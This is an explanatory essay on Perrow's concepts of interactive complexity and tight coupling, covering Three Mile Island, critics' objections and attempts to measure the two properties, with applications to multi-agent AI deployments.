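# Measuring interactive complexity and tight coupling in AI systems

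## What are interactive complexity and tight coupling, and what would it take to measure them?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984, new edition 1999), the sociologist Charles Perrow used two properties of technological systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling, to explain why some accidents happen even where competent people are trying to prevent them. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in sequences that nobody planned or expected, or that the people present cannot see or understand at the time. Tight coupling is a lack of time, slack or substitutes between parts, so that trouble in one quickly reaches the next. Perrow argued that a system with a great deal of both will sooner or later have an accident that nobody could have prevented. He developed the argument using nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft and ships. Later writers have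 applied it to software and to AI, where companies now connect models to each other and let them act with little supervision.

Judging one AI system riskier than another on grounds of interactive complexity and tight coupling requires a way to measure both properties in each. Perrow supplied lists of features and a chart, but no scoring rule, and critics have complained of "ill-defined concepts".

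### Three Mile Island

Perrow came to the idea in 1979, while advising the presidential commission that investigated the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In this type of plant, water under high pressure carries heat out of the reactor core and passes it to a second loop of water, which turns to steam and drives the turbine. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the commission's account, describes the accident almost second by second.

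Shortly after four in the morning on 28 March, the pumps feeding the second loop stopped. The probable cause was water leaking into the air system that worked some valves, a fault that had occurred at least twice before. The turbine shut down, pressure rose in the first loop, and a relief valve opened. Eight seconds in, control rods dropped into the core and stopped the nuclear reaction. These responses followed the design. But radioactive decay went on producing heat, and the emergency pumps that should have helped to carry it away were pushing against closed valves. Two lights on the control panel showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one light and the operator missed the other.

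Thirteen seconds in, the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. The light on the panel showed only that the electric power to the valve had gone off, and the operators took that to mean the valve had shut. Cooling water poured out for two hours and 22 minutes. Because the plant had no gauge for the water over the core, the operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank attached to the first loop. Steam forming in the core pushed water into that tank, so its level rose while the core was being uncovered. The operators had been trained never to let the system fill up completely, and they cut back the emergency water that was protecting the core. More than half of the core melted. The building around it held, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports no detectable effects on anyone's health.

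Perrow later summed up the case in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, and counted four failures. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could have handled any of them easily if it had come alone. The commission, however, concluded that the closed emergency valves, which someone noticed after eight minutes, had no significant effect on the outcome except to add to the confusion, so at least one of the four failures mattered mainly because it confused the operators. The commission also held that falling pressure and a steady temperature should have alerted the crew to a leak, and it blamed their training. Perrow answered that the crew did what they had learned to do, and that the plant's designers had not imagined that steam could cause misleading instrument readings.

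### System accidents and component failure accidents

Perrow calls such an event a system accident, or normal accident, in which several failures interact in ways that nobody anticipated. "Normal" describes the character of the system, not how often the accidents happen. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he wrote. Component failure accidents are far more common. In these, a part fails and the consequences follow a path that people can understand and could have guarded against. When a dam breaks, for example, people may be unable to stop the failure, but they can understand it.

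In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) counted an accident as a system accident only if everyone involved was trying hard to play safe. He therefore excluded Chernobyl, Bhopal, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and Fukushima, which he attributed to management failures. *Accidents, Normal* also excludes the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. In his view, complexity and coupling may have made these disasters worse but did not cause them. This makes measurement awkward, because a score for the two properties should forecast system accidents in particular, and testing it requires first separating system accidents from other accidents, partly by judging how hard people had tried to play safe.

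### The features on Perrow's lists

Perrow described each property through a list of features and their opposites.

| Interactively complex systems | Linear systems |
|---|---|
| Parts sit close together | Parts stand apart |
| Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections |
| Interconnected subsystems | Separate subsystems |
| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
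| Multiple, interacting controls | Separate controls with one purpose each |
| Indirect information | Direct information |
| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding |

| Tightly coupled systems | Loosely coupled systems |
|---|---|
| Processing cannot wait | Processing can wait |
| Steps come in a fixed order | The order can change |
| One method reaches the goal | Other methods exist |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment and staff | Slack is possible |
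| Buffers and backups only where designers put them | People can find buffers and backups by luck |
| Few substitutes, all planned in advance | People can improvise substitutes |

A common-mode connection is one component that serves several others, so its failure affects them all at once. A feedback loop returns the output of a later stage to an earlier one, as when a chemical plant uses waste heat from one part of the process to warm an earlier part. Indirect information is a reading used as a proxy for what people care about, such as the valve light and the pressurizer gauge at Three Mile Island.

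Perrow's example of the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* shows why proximity, the first entry, matters. The tanker grazed a submerged wreck near New Orleans, and the gash happened to be where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, then past a shaft seal into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The cargo and the engines were close together but had no working connection.

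Tight coupling is easier to picture. A chemical reaction cannot be paused while staff decide what to do, its steps must happen in a fixed order, and a missing ingredient has few substitutes. Staff can still sometimes improvise in a tightly coupled system. At Three Mile Island, they kept coolant moving with two pumps not designed for the purpose. One soon failed, but the other ran for days.

Both tables list limits on substitution. A rater who notices that a part has no replacement will therefore raise the system's scores on both properties, which may make the two look more closely related than they are. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) go further, arguing that tightly coupled design itself leads to interactive complexity (*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*).

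### The chart

Perrow nevertheless charted 23 kinds of system with the two properties as separate axes. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, the combination in which he expected system accidents. Dams are tightly coupled but linear, so one failure brings on others in an order that engineers understand. Universities are complex but loosely coupled. Their parts affect each other in unexpected ways, but a colleague can replace an absent teacher and a committee can reverse a bad decision next term. Assembly lines are linear and loosely coupled, and a fault halfway down the line does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end.

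Systems differ in degree on both dimensions, and a system's position can change. Air traffic control was more tightly coupled before separation rules and narrow routes put more room between aircraft. Size and sophistication are poor guides to interactive complexity. For example, Perrow classified the production of fighter planes as linear. He stressed that nearly all interactions are planned and visible even in the most complex systems, which have only somewhat more interactions that are unplanned or hidden. A measure of interactive complexity therefore has to capture a small number of interactions that, by definition, nobody has listed.

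### What depends on the observer

Interactive complexity therefore depends partly on the people observing the system. Perrow gives the case of a crane operator who sees the hoist fail with a heavy load over a boiler. No one planned for the load to hit the boiler, but the operator knows what will happen, so Perrow does not class the interaction as complex. The oil leak on the tanker was a complex interaction because the crew could not see the leak and had no reason to look for it.

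A system's complexity can therefore rise or fall even when its equipment stays the same. Perrow quotes an engineer at a petrochemical plant who thought that a recent catastrophic failure was unlikely to recur soon, because everybody remembered it, but feared that the lesson would fade as the staff turned over. At Three Mile Island, people's understanding of the plant changed within a single morning. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core, though the commission left open who had prompted the crew to close the backup valve. Sammarco, in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, accounts for this by separating internal from external complexity. Internal complexity is structural, and an analyst can read it off a diagram. External complexity is how predictable, observable and usable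 the system is for its operator, so measuring it requires studying operators.

Tight coupling is mostly about time and buffers, so much of it can be measured with a clock and an inventory. But the time that matters is relative to human thinking. If everything happens slowly on that scale, the system is not tightly coupled, as a *Book Review* written for a university course on Perrow's work points out. At Three Mile Island, the crew had more than two hours to close a backup valve that would have stopped the leak, but they didn't understand what was wrong. The time people need to recover depends on how well they can follow events, so coupling, like complexity, depends partly on the observer.

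### What a usable measure needs

To operationalize a concept is to turn it into something that people can observe and score by a stated procedure. To measure temperature, for example, a nurse puts a thermometer under a patient's tongue, waits for the reading to settle and writes down the number. A second nurse who repeats the steps gets nearly the same result. This agreement between raters is a form of reliability. Thermometers built on different physical principles also agree with each other, and their readings rise when an object gets hotter and fall when it cools. This is evidence of construct validity, meaning that the measure captures the concept it is named after. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl. Predictive validity is how well a measure forecasts the outcome that people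 care about. A thermometer forecasts very well when water will boil, but much less well how ill a patient will be tomorrow, even though it measures the patient's temperature accurately.

A measure can meet one of these requirements without meeting another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, warns that a test can return the same score every time and still miss much of its target. Counting components to measure interactive complexity would have this problem. Two raters with the same parts list would get the same count, but it would rank a fighter-plane factory far above a university, which is the reverse of what Perrow meant. Scoring "limited understanding" would be closer to the central idea, but raters could easily disagree, as Perrow and the commission did when they studied the same accident and reached different conclusions about what its operators could have been expected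 to understand.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) notes that abstract concepts, unlike length and weight, have no definite metric, and borrows a four-stage method from social science for measuring them. The researcher starts from a background concept, the loose family of meanings a term has, narrows it to a systematised concept, and builds an instrument that yields measurements. For tight coupling in a payments department, the background concept would be lack of slack. The systematised concept might be the time during which staff can still recall a wrong payment, the instrument a query on the bank's transaction log, and the measurement, say, forty minutes. Each step leaves something out, in this case everything about substitutes and fixed sequences, and the researcher has to argue that what remains still counts as tight coupling.

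AI research has a mixed record of making such arguments. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests for language models. About half of the benchmark articles discussed whether their benchmark was valid, and nearly all had at least one weakness. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing results.

Predictive validity will be the hardest requirement to meet, because accidents are rare. Testing it also requires data on systems that did not fail. Perrow complained that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame them, and that no one checks the plants that had both and ran without trouble.

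### The parts of an AI deployment

An AI deployment is one or more AI models in use, together with the data, tools, software, people and organisation around them. *The Missing Variable* (2025) similarly describes AI-enabled systems as human operators, technical components and organisational processes, and argues that an accident analysis has to examine how these interact. Perrow's checklist of components also applies easily to AI deployments: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment.

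A company might pay its suppliers with the help of agents, which are AI models that take actions through tools over many steps. One agent reads incoming invoices, another checks them against orders, and a third schedules the payments. A clerk approves payments above a set amount. The models and the payment software are equipment, the approval limit is a procedure, the invoices are supplies, and the suppliers, the bank and any fraudsters belong to the environment. If all three agents run on the same model, that model is a common-mode connection, and the agent that checks invoices may make the same mistake as the agent that reads them.

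*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that applying Perrow to a particular deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions. It also requires a stated loss, because calling a deployment "risky" means little without saying what might go wrong. In systems safety engineering, which *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies to AI, a hazard is a system state that can lead to a specified loss. In the payments example, a hazard would be an approved payment with a fraudster's account number.

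Researchers have proposed or tried five kinds of measure that might supply such an account. The first is a dependency graph, a map of the deployment's components with arrows showing which ones rely on another's output. It makes features such as common-mode connections and feedback loops visible. The second is an experiment that plants a mistake with one agent and tracks how far it spreads among the others. The third and fourth bear on coupling. The third compares how fast agents act with how fast people can notice and intervene, and the fourth is how quickly a provider's change to a model reaches the products built on it. The fifth is how concentrated the use of shared models is across companies. If the supplier, the bank and the payments department all rely on one provider's model, a flaw in it is present in all three at once.

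## Why do critics say the two dimensions cannot be measured?

Long before companies connected AI agents to each other, critics questioned whether anyone could measure Perrow's two properties. Their objections apply to all five of these measures. Most critics say that Perrow did not supply a way to measure the properties and that his chart is no substitute for one. Few say that measurement is impossible. Some of their arguments are much stronger than others.

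### Lists without a scoring rule

Hopkins (1999) argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* that Perrow's concepts are so poorly defined that it is unclear which accidents the theory covers. He also complained of "the absence of criteria for measuring complexity and coupling", which Sammarco quotes to explain why the theory needs quantitative measures.

Perrow's lists give no threshold for deciding whether a feature is present and no weights for combining the features. Suppose one AI deployment has two of the eight features of interactive complexity (common-mode connections and feedback loops) and another has three (proximity, limited substitutions and indirect information). If every feature counts equally, the second deployment is more complex. If common-mode connections count three times as much as any other feature, the first is more complex, scoring four against three. Perrow gave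 no reason to prefer either weighting, and he did not say how many feedback loops a system needs before a rater should count that feature as present.

The vagueness of Perrow's concepts makes accidents hard to classify even when analysts know how they happened. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a review of accident theories by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, applies the concepts to a train collision on a single-track line at Åsta. The railway was mostly linear, because anyone who knows how the switches are set can predict where a train will go, although its relays could occasionally show a green light for a second or two when the signal should have been red. It was also tightly coupled, because trains cannot swerve and the control centre had no effective way to reach the crews. The collision was probably not a system accident, since a single error was enough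 to cause it, but the review also finds a case for calling it one, because the crews were running on their own in a system that needed central control. Hopkins is therefore right that Perrow did not supply a rule for classifying such cases, but his objection does not rule out someone else writing one.

### Few accidents to test against

Hopkins also objected that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he went on to question whether even the founding case belongs in that category. Perrow conceded much of this, since he excluded even Bhopal and Chernobyl.

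Systems can be scored even if the category of system accidents is small, but there are then few accidents to test the scores against. Near misses would help. *Accidents, Normal* reports that after Bhopal the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None caused a disaster on that scale, because that also requires the right wind, people living nearby and a lack of warning. Those conditions don't depend on how the plant's parts interact, so a count of releases would test a measure of complexity better than a count of deaths. Someone would still have to decide which of the 17 were system accidents.

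### A chart that does not match the accident record

In the most detailed critique, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues agree with Perrow that complex designs are harder to analyse, test and manage in a crisis, but they say that his chart gives wrong results. Nuclear weapons and aircraft appear among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and commercial aircraft have a very low accident rate. Mining is fairly low on the chart but has a long history of killing people. Manufacturing is in the lowest quadrant, although many refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates.

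Two of these examples are weaker than they look. Perrow's chart separates chemical plants from "most manufacturing" and places them among the complex, tightly coupled systems, so their accidents fit his scheme. He also said that typical mining accidents are component failures, which his theory is not meant to predict.

This defence makes the chart harder to check, however, because researchers must first pick the system accidents out of the ordinary accident statistics. SINTEF struggled to classify even one train collision. The statistics are also incomplete. Perrow pointed out that petrochemical companies give much of their most dangerous work to contractors, whose deaths do not appear in the industry's figures.

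Aviation is the critics' best example, and much depends on whether accidents are counted per flight or per year. In about 2001, Perrow accepted that commercial flying was about as safe as anything risky can be, but he also expected the growth of air travel to bring a catastrophic accident every month. Both could be true. If one flight in a million crashed and airlines made 30 million flights a year, there would be 30 crashes a year, although each passenger would be very safe.

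Researchers interpret the safety record of aircraft carrier landings differently. SINTEF cites La Porte and Consolini, who reported that a carrier typically completes more than 10,000 landings in a six-month deployment without an accident. Dulac and colleagues reply that the accident rate is relatively high compared with many other high-risk activities. They want researchers to compare accident rates for a particular activity over a common period of operation, which would at least make the two claims comparable.

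### Different hazards on one chart

Leveson and colleagues trace part of the mismatch to Perrow's practice of comparing systems with different hazards. They define risk as the likelihood of an event combined with its consequences, and they say that the chart deals only with likelihood and doesn't specify the event. Perrow had noticed that bakeries transform their materials, as chemical plants do, but are not high-risk, and he attributed this to bakeries having only linear interactions. Leveson and colleagues instead argue that a bakery's process does not produce large amounts of energy or toxins, so it would be safe from disasters involving them even if its interactions were complex. Similarly, refining oil at high temperature is more dangerous than making teddy bears, however well the refinery's designers arrange its parts.

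Perrow did distinguish complexity from catastrophic potential, and he gave universities as an example of a complex system that cannot kill hundreds of people at once. Reading his chart as a ranking of risks therefore misuses it. The objection does not invalidate a score for complexity alone, but it does limit what comparing scores can show. An agent that pays suppliers and one that suggests recipes could have the same score without being equally risky.

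### A circular argument

Perrow himself pointed out a more basic problem. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote in full (1999 edition, p. 97), he admitted that he might have placed systems using scores "inferred from a rough idea of the frequency of system accidents". In his example, an analyst who knows that air traffic control causes few accidents may assume that it cannot be very complex or tightly coupled, and then look for evidence of that.

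If accident frequency helped to decide where a system went on Perrow's chart, the chart cannot be evidence that complexity and coupling cause accidents. The reasoning would be circular, as it would be if an exam board rated the difficulty of its papers by how many candidates failed and then announced that difficult papers have high failure rates. The board would get that result even if the questions on every paper were equally hard.

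The claim that Perrow drew his chart from accident records seems to conflict with the complaint that the chart does not match them. But Perrow was writing about system accidents, while his critics cite accidents of every kind. He may also have used accident frequency to place some systems but not others. He said himself that the extent of the problem was unknown.

Perrow thought he could not avoid the possible circularity, because he had developed his scheme from the same systems he placed on the chart. He suggested that others test it on new systems, collect data using more rigorous concepts and vary the placements of the systems he had charted. Varying the placements would check whether his conclusions still hold when systems such as dams or aircraft are moved slightly on the chart.

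### Scoring designs: the case of air traffic control

Leveson and colleagues believe the problem in the footnote can be solved. They propose to define complexity and coupling more carefully, distinguish between their types, and score a system by observing its engineered features directly, regardless of its industry. Perrow's chart has one mark for all nuclear plants, but the physics of a nuclear reaction does not determine the design of the plant. The United States long mandated one basic design, while other countries built different ones.

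Perrow's own writing supports the critics on this point and shows that his chart is cruder than the theory behind it. He noted that Canadian reactors are reportedly more forgiving and less efficient than American ones, and he wrote in his book that, strictly speaking, only interactions are linear or complex, not whole systems.

The critics' main example is air traffic control. La Porte and Consolini studied it along with two aircraft carriers, the management of a power grid, and firefighting teams. These and similar studies led to the idea of the "high reliability organisation", which runs a hazardous operation for long periods with very few accidents. Some of the researchers argued that air traffic control was a counterexample to Perrow's theory because it was complex and tightly coupled but still safe.

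Leveson and colleagues reply that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. They divided the airspace into sectors and each flight into phases: take-off and landing, the journey, and arrival. Sectors and phases interact only at limited, controlled points, such as when one controller hands an aircraft over to the next. Controllers keep enough distance between aircraft that controllers can usually correct a mistake before it endangers anyone. Different kinds of aircraft and flight use separate airspace, so pilots navigating by sight do not mix with those flying on instruments. Separate onboard devices warn pilots of nearby aircraft and of the ground.

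The system does not look interactively complex either. La Porte and Consolini wrote that people in these organisations have "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work. Dulac and colleagues point out that this is almost the opposite of interactive complexity as Perrow defined it.

The engineers' reading is more convincing, and it agrees with Perrow's own view that separation rules had loosened the system over time. It rests on facts that do not depend on the safety record. A researcher can measure the distance between aircraft without knowing how many have collided, so scoring a design this way avoids circular reasoning. But the case also shows a strong need for a classification rule, because two groups of specialists classified the same system in opposite ways. Leveson and colleagues list the features of air traffic control and judge it to be loosely coupled without calculating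 a score, so for now their conclusion also depends on expert judgment.

Another disagreement is about spaceflight. Perrow charted space missions as complex and tightly coupled, whereas Leveson and colleagues say that spacecraft designers favour very conservative, loosely coupled designs. Yet Dulac and colleagues, who include three of the four people in Leveson's group, describe a space shuttle with some 4,000 critical components and, at any time, more than 3,000 waivers, which are permissions to fly with problems that engineers had not fully resolved. The two descriptions are compatible. Unresolved problems are a sign of limited understanding, which is part of complexity, and a poorly understood spacecraft can still have plenty of slack. Perrow's single mark for "space missions" does not show this difference.

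### Several kinds of complexity and coupling

Engineers also divide the two properties more finely than Perrow did. Leveson and colleagues mention interactive, structural and dynamic complexity, and coupling through time, control, data and structure. In a payments department, an agent that checks invoices depends on data from the agent that reads them, while the agent that schedules payments may depend on when the bank closes its daily batch. Giving the staff an extra day would loosen the time coupling but not the data coupling, because a misread invoice would still be wrong a day later. A single coupling score would not show which of the two had loosened.

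The critics' definitions differ from Perrow's. For Dulac and colleagues, each part of a tightly coupled system has close links to many other parts, while Perrow put more weight on time and slack. In a line of dominoes, each domino touches only its neighbours, so a count of links would make the line loosely coupled. By Perrow's definition it is tightly coupled, because nobody can pause the fall partway. A definition based on links also makes it harder to score coupling separately from complexity. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, Perrow later linked complexity to organisational structure and coupling to process, which suggests that he meant to keep them apart.

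Both properties are also hard to measure because they can change during an accident. SINTEF's example is a gas blow-out at Snorre A, an offshore platform in Norway. The staff who planned the work on one of its wells thought the job was neither particularly complex nor dangerous. After the crew lost control of the well, they could not directly observe what was happening in it. They needed more drilling mud to regain control, but a supply ship might have ignited the gas bubbling up through the sea. They also needed the main power supply to pump the mud, but it was off because it might have started a fire too. Nobody had foreseen that the precautions against fire would cut off what the crew needed to stop the gas.

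The psychologist Karl Weick made a similar argument about the collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife in 1977. The airport was unusually crowded and visibility was poor, so the system was more complex and more tightly coupled than usual for its controllers, and errors in radio communication then made it worse. Charles Perrow had noticed something similar himself. *Normal Accidents* (1999) includes his story about a morning when buses, generators, coffee and a loaned key all turn out to be connected, and the system is "suddenly more tightly coupled than we had realized". A score taken on a quiet day may therefore be accurate for that day but too low for the day of an accident.

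Not every such accident begins with a failure. Perrow defined accidents in terms of failures, but Leveson and colleagues describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which every component met its requirements. The spacecraft's legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during descent. Engineers expected this noise, and the legs were working properly. As specified, the software interpreted the signals as a landing and shut down the engines too early. A method that only breaks components one by one and observes the results would have missed this interaction.

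### Could any result count against Perrow?

Silvast and Kelman (2013) asked in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* whether any evidence could disprove Perrow's theory, and concluded that apparently none could. A system that has never had a normal accident may still have one tomorrow, so a clean record doesn't disprove the theory. And whether a normal accident has happened depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system.

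The first point is right about the claim that an accident will happen "sooner or later", because that claim has no deadline. A claim about rates is different. Suppose someone predicts that plants with high scores have at least one system accident per 1,000 years of operation. If accidents occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of seeing none in *T* years of operation, when the expected rate is *λ* a year, is

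$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda T}.$$

With *λ* = 0.001 and 5,000 years of operation added up across all the plants, the probability of no accidents is about 0.7 per cent. A clean record would be strong evidence against the prediction, but not against Perrow's claim that an accident will happen "sooner or later".

The second point is harder to answer, and Perrow's own examples illustrate it. Before 2000, many people feared that computers that stored years as two digits would fail together. Some systems failed, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought, and that his theory suits single systems, such as a plant or an aircraft, which may be only loosely coupled to others. That was a reasonable response to the evidence, but he limited the theory in this way after he knew the outcome.

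He also discussed the dioxin contamination of an 18-storey government building in Binghamton, New York. He called the accident in the building a simple component failure accident. But the organisations that fought over the cause and the clean-up got in each other's way, which he compared to interactive complexity, and he concluded that a whole field of organisations can have a system accident. The same event can therefore be classified as either type of accident, depending on whether the analysis covers the building or the organisations involved.

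Silvast and Kelman nevertheless think that designers and operators should learn the theory. Even if it is a truism, they say, society does not act as though it were true. That is a good reason to keep complexity and coupling in mind when building something, but it does not help someone decide which of two deployments needs more supervision.

### What a measure for AI would have to do

Perrow believed that someone had already made the two properties measurable. *Accidents, Normal* credits a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker with doing so effectively for chemical plants. To answer the critics, a measure for an AI deployment, such as the payments department with its three agents, would have to meet these conditions:

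- It names the hazard, for instance an approved payment to a fraudster's account, and compares deployments that share it.
- It describes one deployment on one date, with its particular models, tools and approval limits. "AI in finance" is as coarse a category as "space missions", and a new model or a higher approval limit calls for a new score.
- It comes with thresholds and weights that two raters can apply separately and reach nearly the same result.
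- It reports different kinds of coupling and complexity separately, so that the minutes left to recall a payment do not disappear into an average with the number of agents that share a model.
- Raters settle the score before they see the incident log, using features that they can observe without it. They then test the measure on deployments that played no part in its design.
- Its authors fix the boundary and the period of observation in advance, and say what result would count against them. If the supplier's own agents send the invoices, the authors must decide beforehand whether those agents are part of the system.
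- It covers bad days, when the clerk is ill and invoices have piled up, and it looks for harmful interactions between agents that are each doing exactly what their instructions require.

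## What happened when researchers tried to measure them?

Wolf, whom Perrow credited together with Berniker, studied oil refineries. They suit a test of normal accident theory because they do similar work, share the same hazards and leave records of their accidents. Researchers had run very few tests of the theory since 1984, according to *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), the journal article on this work.

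### Counting the states of a refinery

Wolf described a refinery as a set of process units connected by pipes. He called the pipes links, and the points where they meet the units nodes. At the nodes, operators monitor and control parameters such as flow, pressure and temperature. Sammarco (2003), in *A Normal Accident Theory-Based Complexity Assessment Methodology for Safety-Related Embedded Computer Systems*, gives the formula for Wolf's index of interactive complexity, which is the largest number of different states that the whole refinery could be in:

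$$C = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{m}\prod_{k=1}^{r} Q_{ijk}$$

Here *Q* is the number of states that parameter *k* can take at node *j* of process unit *i*, and the formula multiplies these numbers together for the whole plant. A plant with two units, two nodes in each unit and two parameters at each node has eight parameters. If each parameter can be low, normal or high, the index is 3⁸, or 6,561. Adding one more node with two parameters raises it to 59,049.

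Wolf scored coupling by process type. He classed continuous processes as more tightly coupled than semi-continuous and batch processes, where operators have more freedom over timing and sequence.

Wolf applied both scores to 36 refineries that operated between 1992 and 1997. Those with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material and more fires and explosions. This result avoids the circularity of Perrow's chart because Wolf based his scores on each refinery's process units and nodes.

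But the result may reflect refinery size rather than interactive complexity. The index multiplies together the number of possible states of each parameter, so if every parameter has the same number of states, ranking refineries by the index is the same as ranking them by how many parameters they have. Big refineries would then rank highest. They also have more valves and seals that can leak, so they would probably have more releases even if all their interactions were linear. The finding supports Perrow only if it holds among refineries of similar size.

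The index also does not account for whether the parameters affect each other. Two unconnected units at opposite ends of a site add as much to the score as two units that share a cooling supply. An additional instrument could also make a plant look worse if the analyst counts the parameters that operators monitor. A gauge for the water over the core at Three Mile Island would then have raised that plant's score, although it might have saved the core.

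Using releases as the outcome is also a problem, because most of them were probably component failure accidents, not system accidents. The two scores may still be useful to a refinery's managers or insurers, who care about every release.

Sammarco objected that the index works only for refineries, since it depends on knowledge of refinery processes, and that Wolf tested it only on accidents typical of refineries. It would be hard to apply to an AI deployment, for example. A pressure reading can sensibly have three states, but a 100-word message between agents, drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary, could take 10⁴⁰⁰ forms. The index would mostly reflect message length, and it would treat a changed spelling and a changed bank account number as equally important.

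### Money and stock as slack

Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied coupling in a sample of 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997. He found a statistically significant link (p = 0.01) between the resources available to a refinery and its accidental releases of hazardous substances. If there were no real link, chance would produce one at least this strong in about one sample in a hundred. The p-value does not measure how strong the link is.

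Wolf concluded that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. Perrow's list of features includes slack in supplies, equipment and staff, all of which cost money. Two refineries could therefore run the same continuous process but differ in coupling, and classifying them by process type would put them in the same group.

*Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, a companion study of 70 refineries over the same years, complicates this. It confirms the link between available resources and releases, and finds that available resources are also linked to workers' injury rates. Capital spending on health, safety and the environment, however, was not significantly related to either outcome. That fits the idea that general slack matters more than safety equipment. But a refinery with money to spare may also have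 newer pipes and more experienced staff, which would protect it whether or not it was tightly coupled. The link with injuries makes this explanation more plausible, since injuries such as falls from ladders rarely result from several interacting failures.

Marley, Ward and Hill (2014), in *Mitigating supply chain disruptions*, studied actual disruptions at a steel-processing plant and its customers. They used logistic regression to estimate how each factor changed the odds that a customer would suffer a disruption. Their results favoured reducing interactive complexity. Slack in the form of high inventory did not protect customers, and it may even have made disruptions more likely.

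Inventory is the most literal kind of slack, so this finding counts against a simple reading of Perrow in which more slack always means less trouble. Marley and colleagues point out that low stocks make problems visible, and they recommend simplifying a system before adding slack to it. Another possible explanation is that managers keep more stock where they already expect trouble, which would be hard to rule out in a study of one plant.

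Other researchers have asked companies directly. Habermann (2009), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Antecedents of Supply Chain Disruptions*, used a survey to look for a connection between complexity and disruptions. A survey can reach many firms, but it has a weakness similar to the problem in Perrow's footnote. Someone who has just been through a disruption may remember the supply chain as more complicated than it was. Habermann's dissertation includes a check for this kind of distortion, which researchers call common-method bias.

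### Counting arrows in a lighting system

Sammarco, an engineer at a US mining-safety laboratory, wanted a measure for computer-controlled machinery. Mines had begun to use driverless vehicles and computerised cutting machines, and Australia recorded 71 computer-related mining incidents between 1995 and 2001. He also wanted something better than a checklist. In 2000, Sharit had modelled an emergency health care system on the assumption that the presence of Perrow's features determines how complex a system is. Sammarco compared this approach, which gives every feature the same weight, to judging a program by its number of lines.

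He counted 13 features on Perrow's lists and kept the three he could observe in a dependency graph of a system's requirements: interconnections, common-mode connections, and multiple interacting controls. All three describe interactive complexity, so he did not measure tight coupling.

For these features he proposed 15 metrics, most of them based on three simple quantities. The in-degree of a point is the number of arrows that end there, and its out-degree is the number that start there. Cyclomatic complexity, which the computer scientist Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976 to measure programs, is

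$$V = e - n + 2,$$

where *e* is the number of arrows and *n* the number of points. It counts the independent paths through a graph, each of which has to include at least one new arrow or point. Two graphs from Sammarco, each with four points, show how the metrics behave:

| | Simple chain | Branching graph |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows | 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 | 1→2, 1→3, 1→4, 2→2, 2→3, 2→4, 3→4 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 | 7 − 4 + 2 = 5 |
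| Out-degree of point 1 | 1 | 3 |
| In-degree of point 4 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose an arrow from 1 to 2 means that point 2 uses the output of point 1. In the branching graph, three other points use the output of point 1, so it is a common-mode connection. Three inputs control point 4.

The three metrics overlap a great deal. Every arrow has one start and one end, so the out-degrees in the branching graph add up to seven, the number of arrows, and so do the in-degrees. With four points, cyclomatic complexity is always the number of arrows minus two. Adding an arrow therefore raises all three totals by one, although they are supposed to represent separate features.

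Sammarco partly solved this problem by calculating the metrics on parts of a graph. In one example, two graphs each have two outputs and a cyclomatic complexity of four, but only the first has outputs that both depend on the same input. When he calculated the complexity of the part behind each output and added the results, the first graph scored six and the second scored two, so this version of the metric detects a common-mode connection.

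He also appears to have counted common-mode connections backwards. In the graphs his software drew, an arrow runs from a variable to the one it depends on. A variable that many others depend on would therefore have a high in-degree, but he used out-degree to count these connections.

### Thirty-two volunteers and an office light

Sammarco tested the metrics on a simulated lighting system for one office. The system kept the room at a chosen brightness as the sunlight changed, switched to another setting when the room had been empty for a while, and let people override it with push buttons. He made a complex and a simpler version for each of three tasks. In one example, the same change to the requested light level altered nine other variables in the complex version and six in the simpler one.

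The subjects were 32 volunteers from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. Each performed all three tasks with both versions, in one of two orders, and then rated how predictable, observable and usable the system was on scales from 1 to 5. Three observers, who did not know what the research was for, took notes that accounted for 30 per cent of the scores. Sammarco excluded four subjects because they gave long runs of top marks, for example on 34 of 36 questions, that did not fit the observers' notes.

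The remaining 28 preferred the simpler versions. On the first task, the median rating for predictability was 2.42 with the complex version and 4.38 with the simpler one. Observability rose from 3.79 to 4.38 and usability from 3.75 to 4.67. Across all three tasks, the differences were very unlikely to be due to chance.

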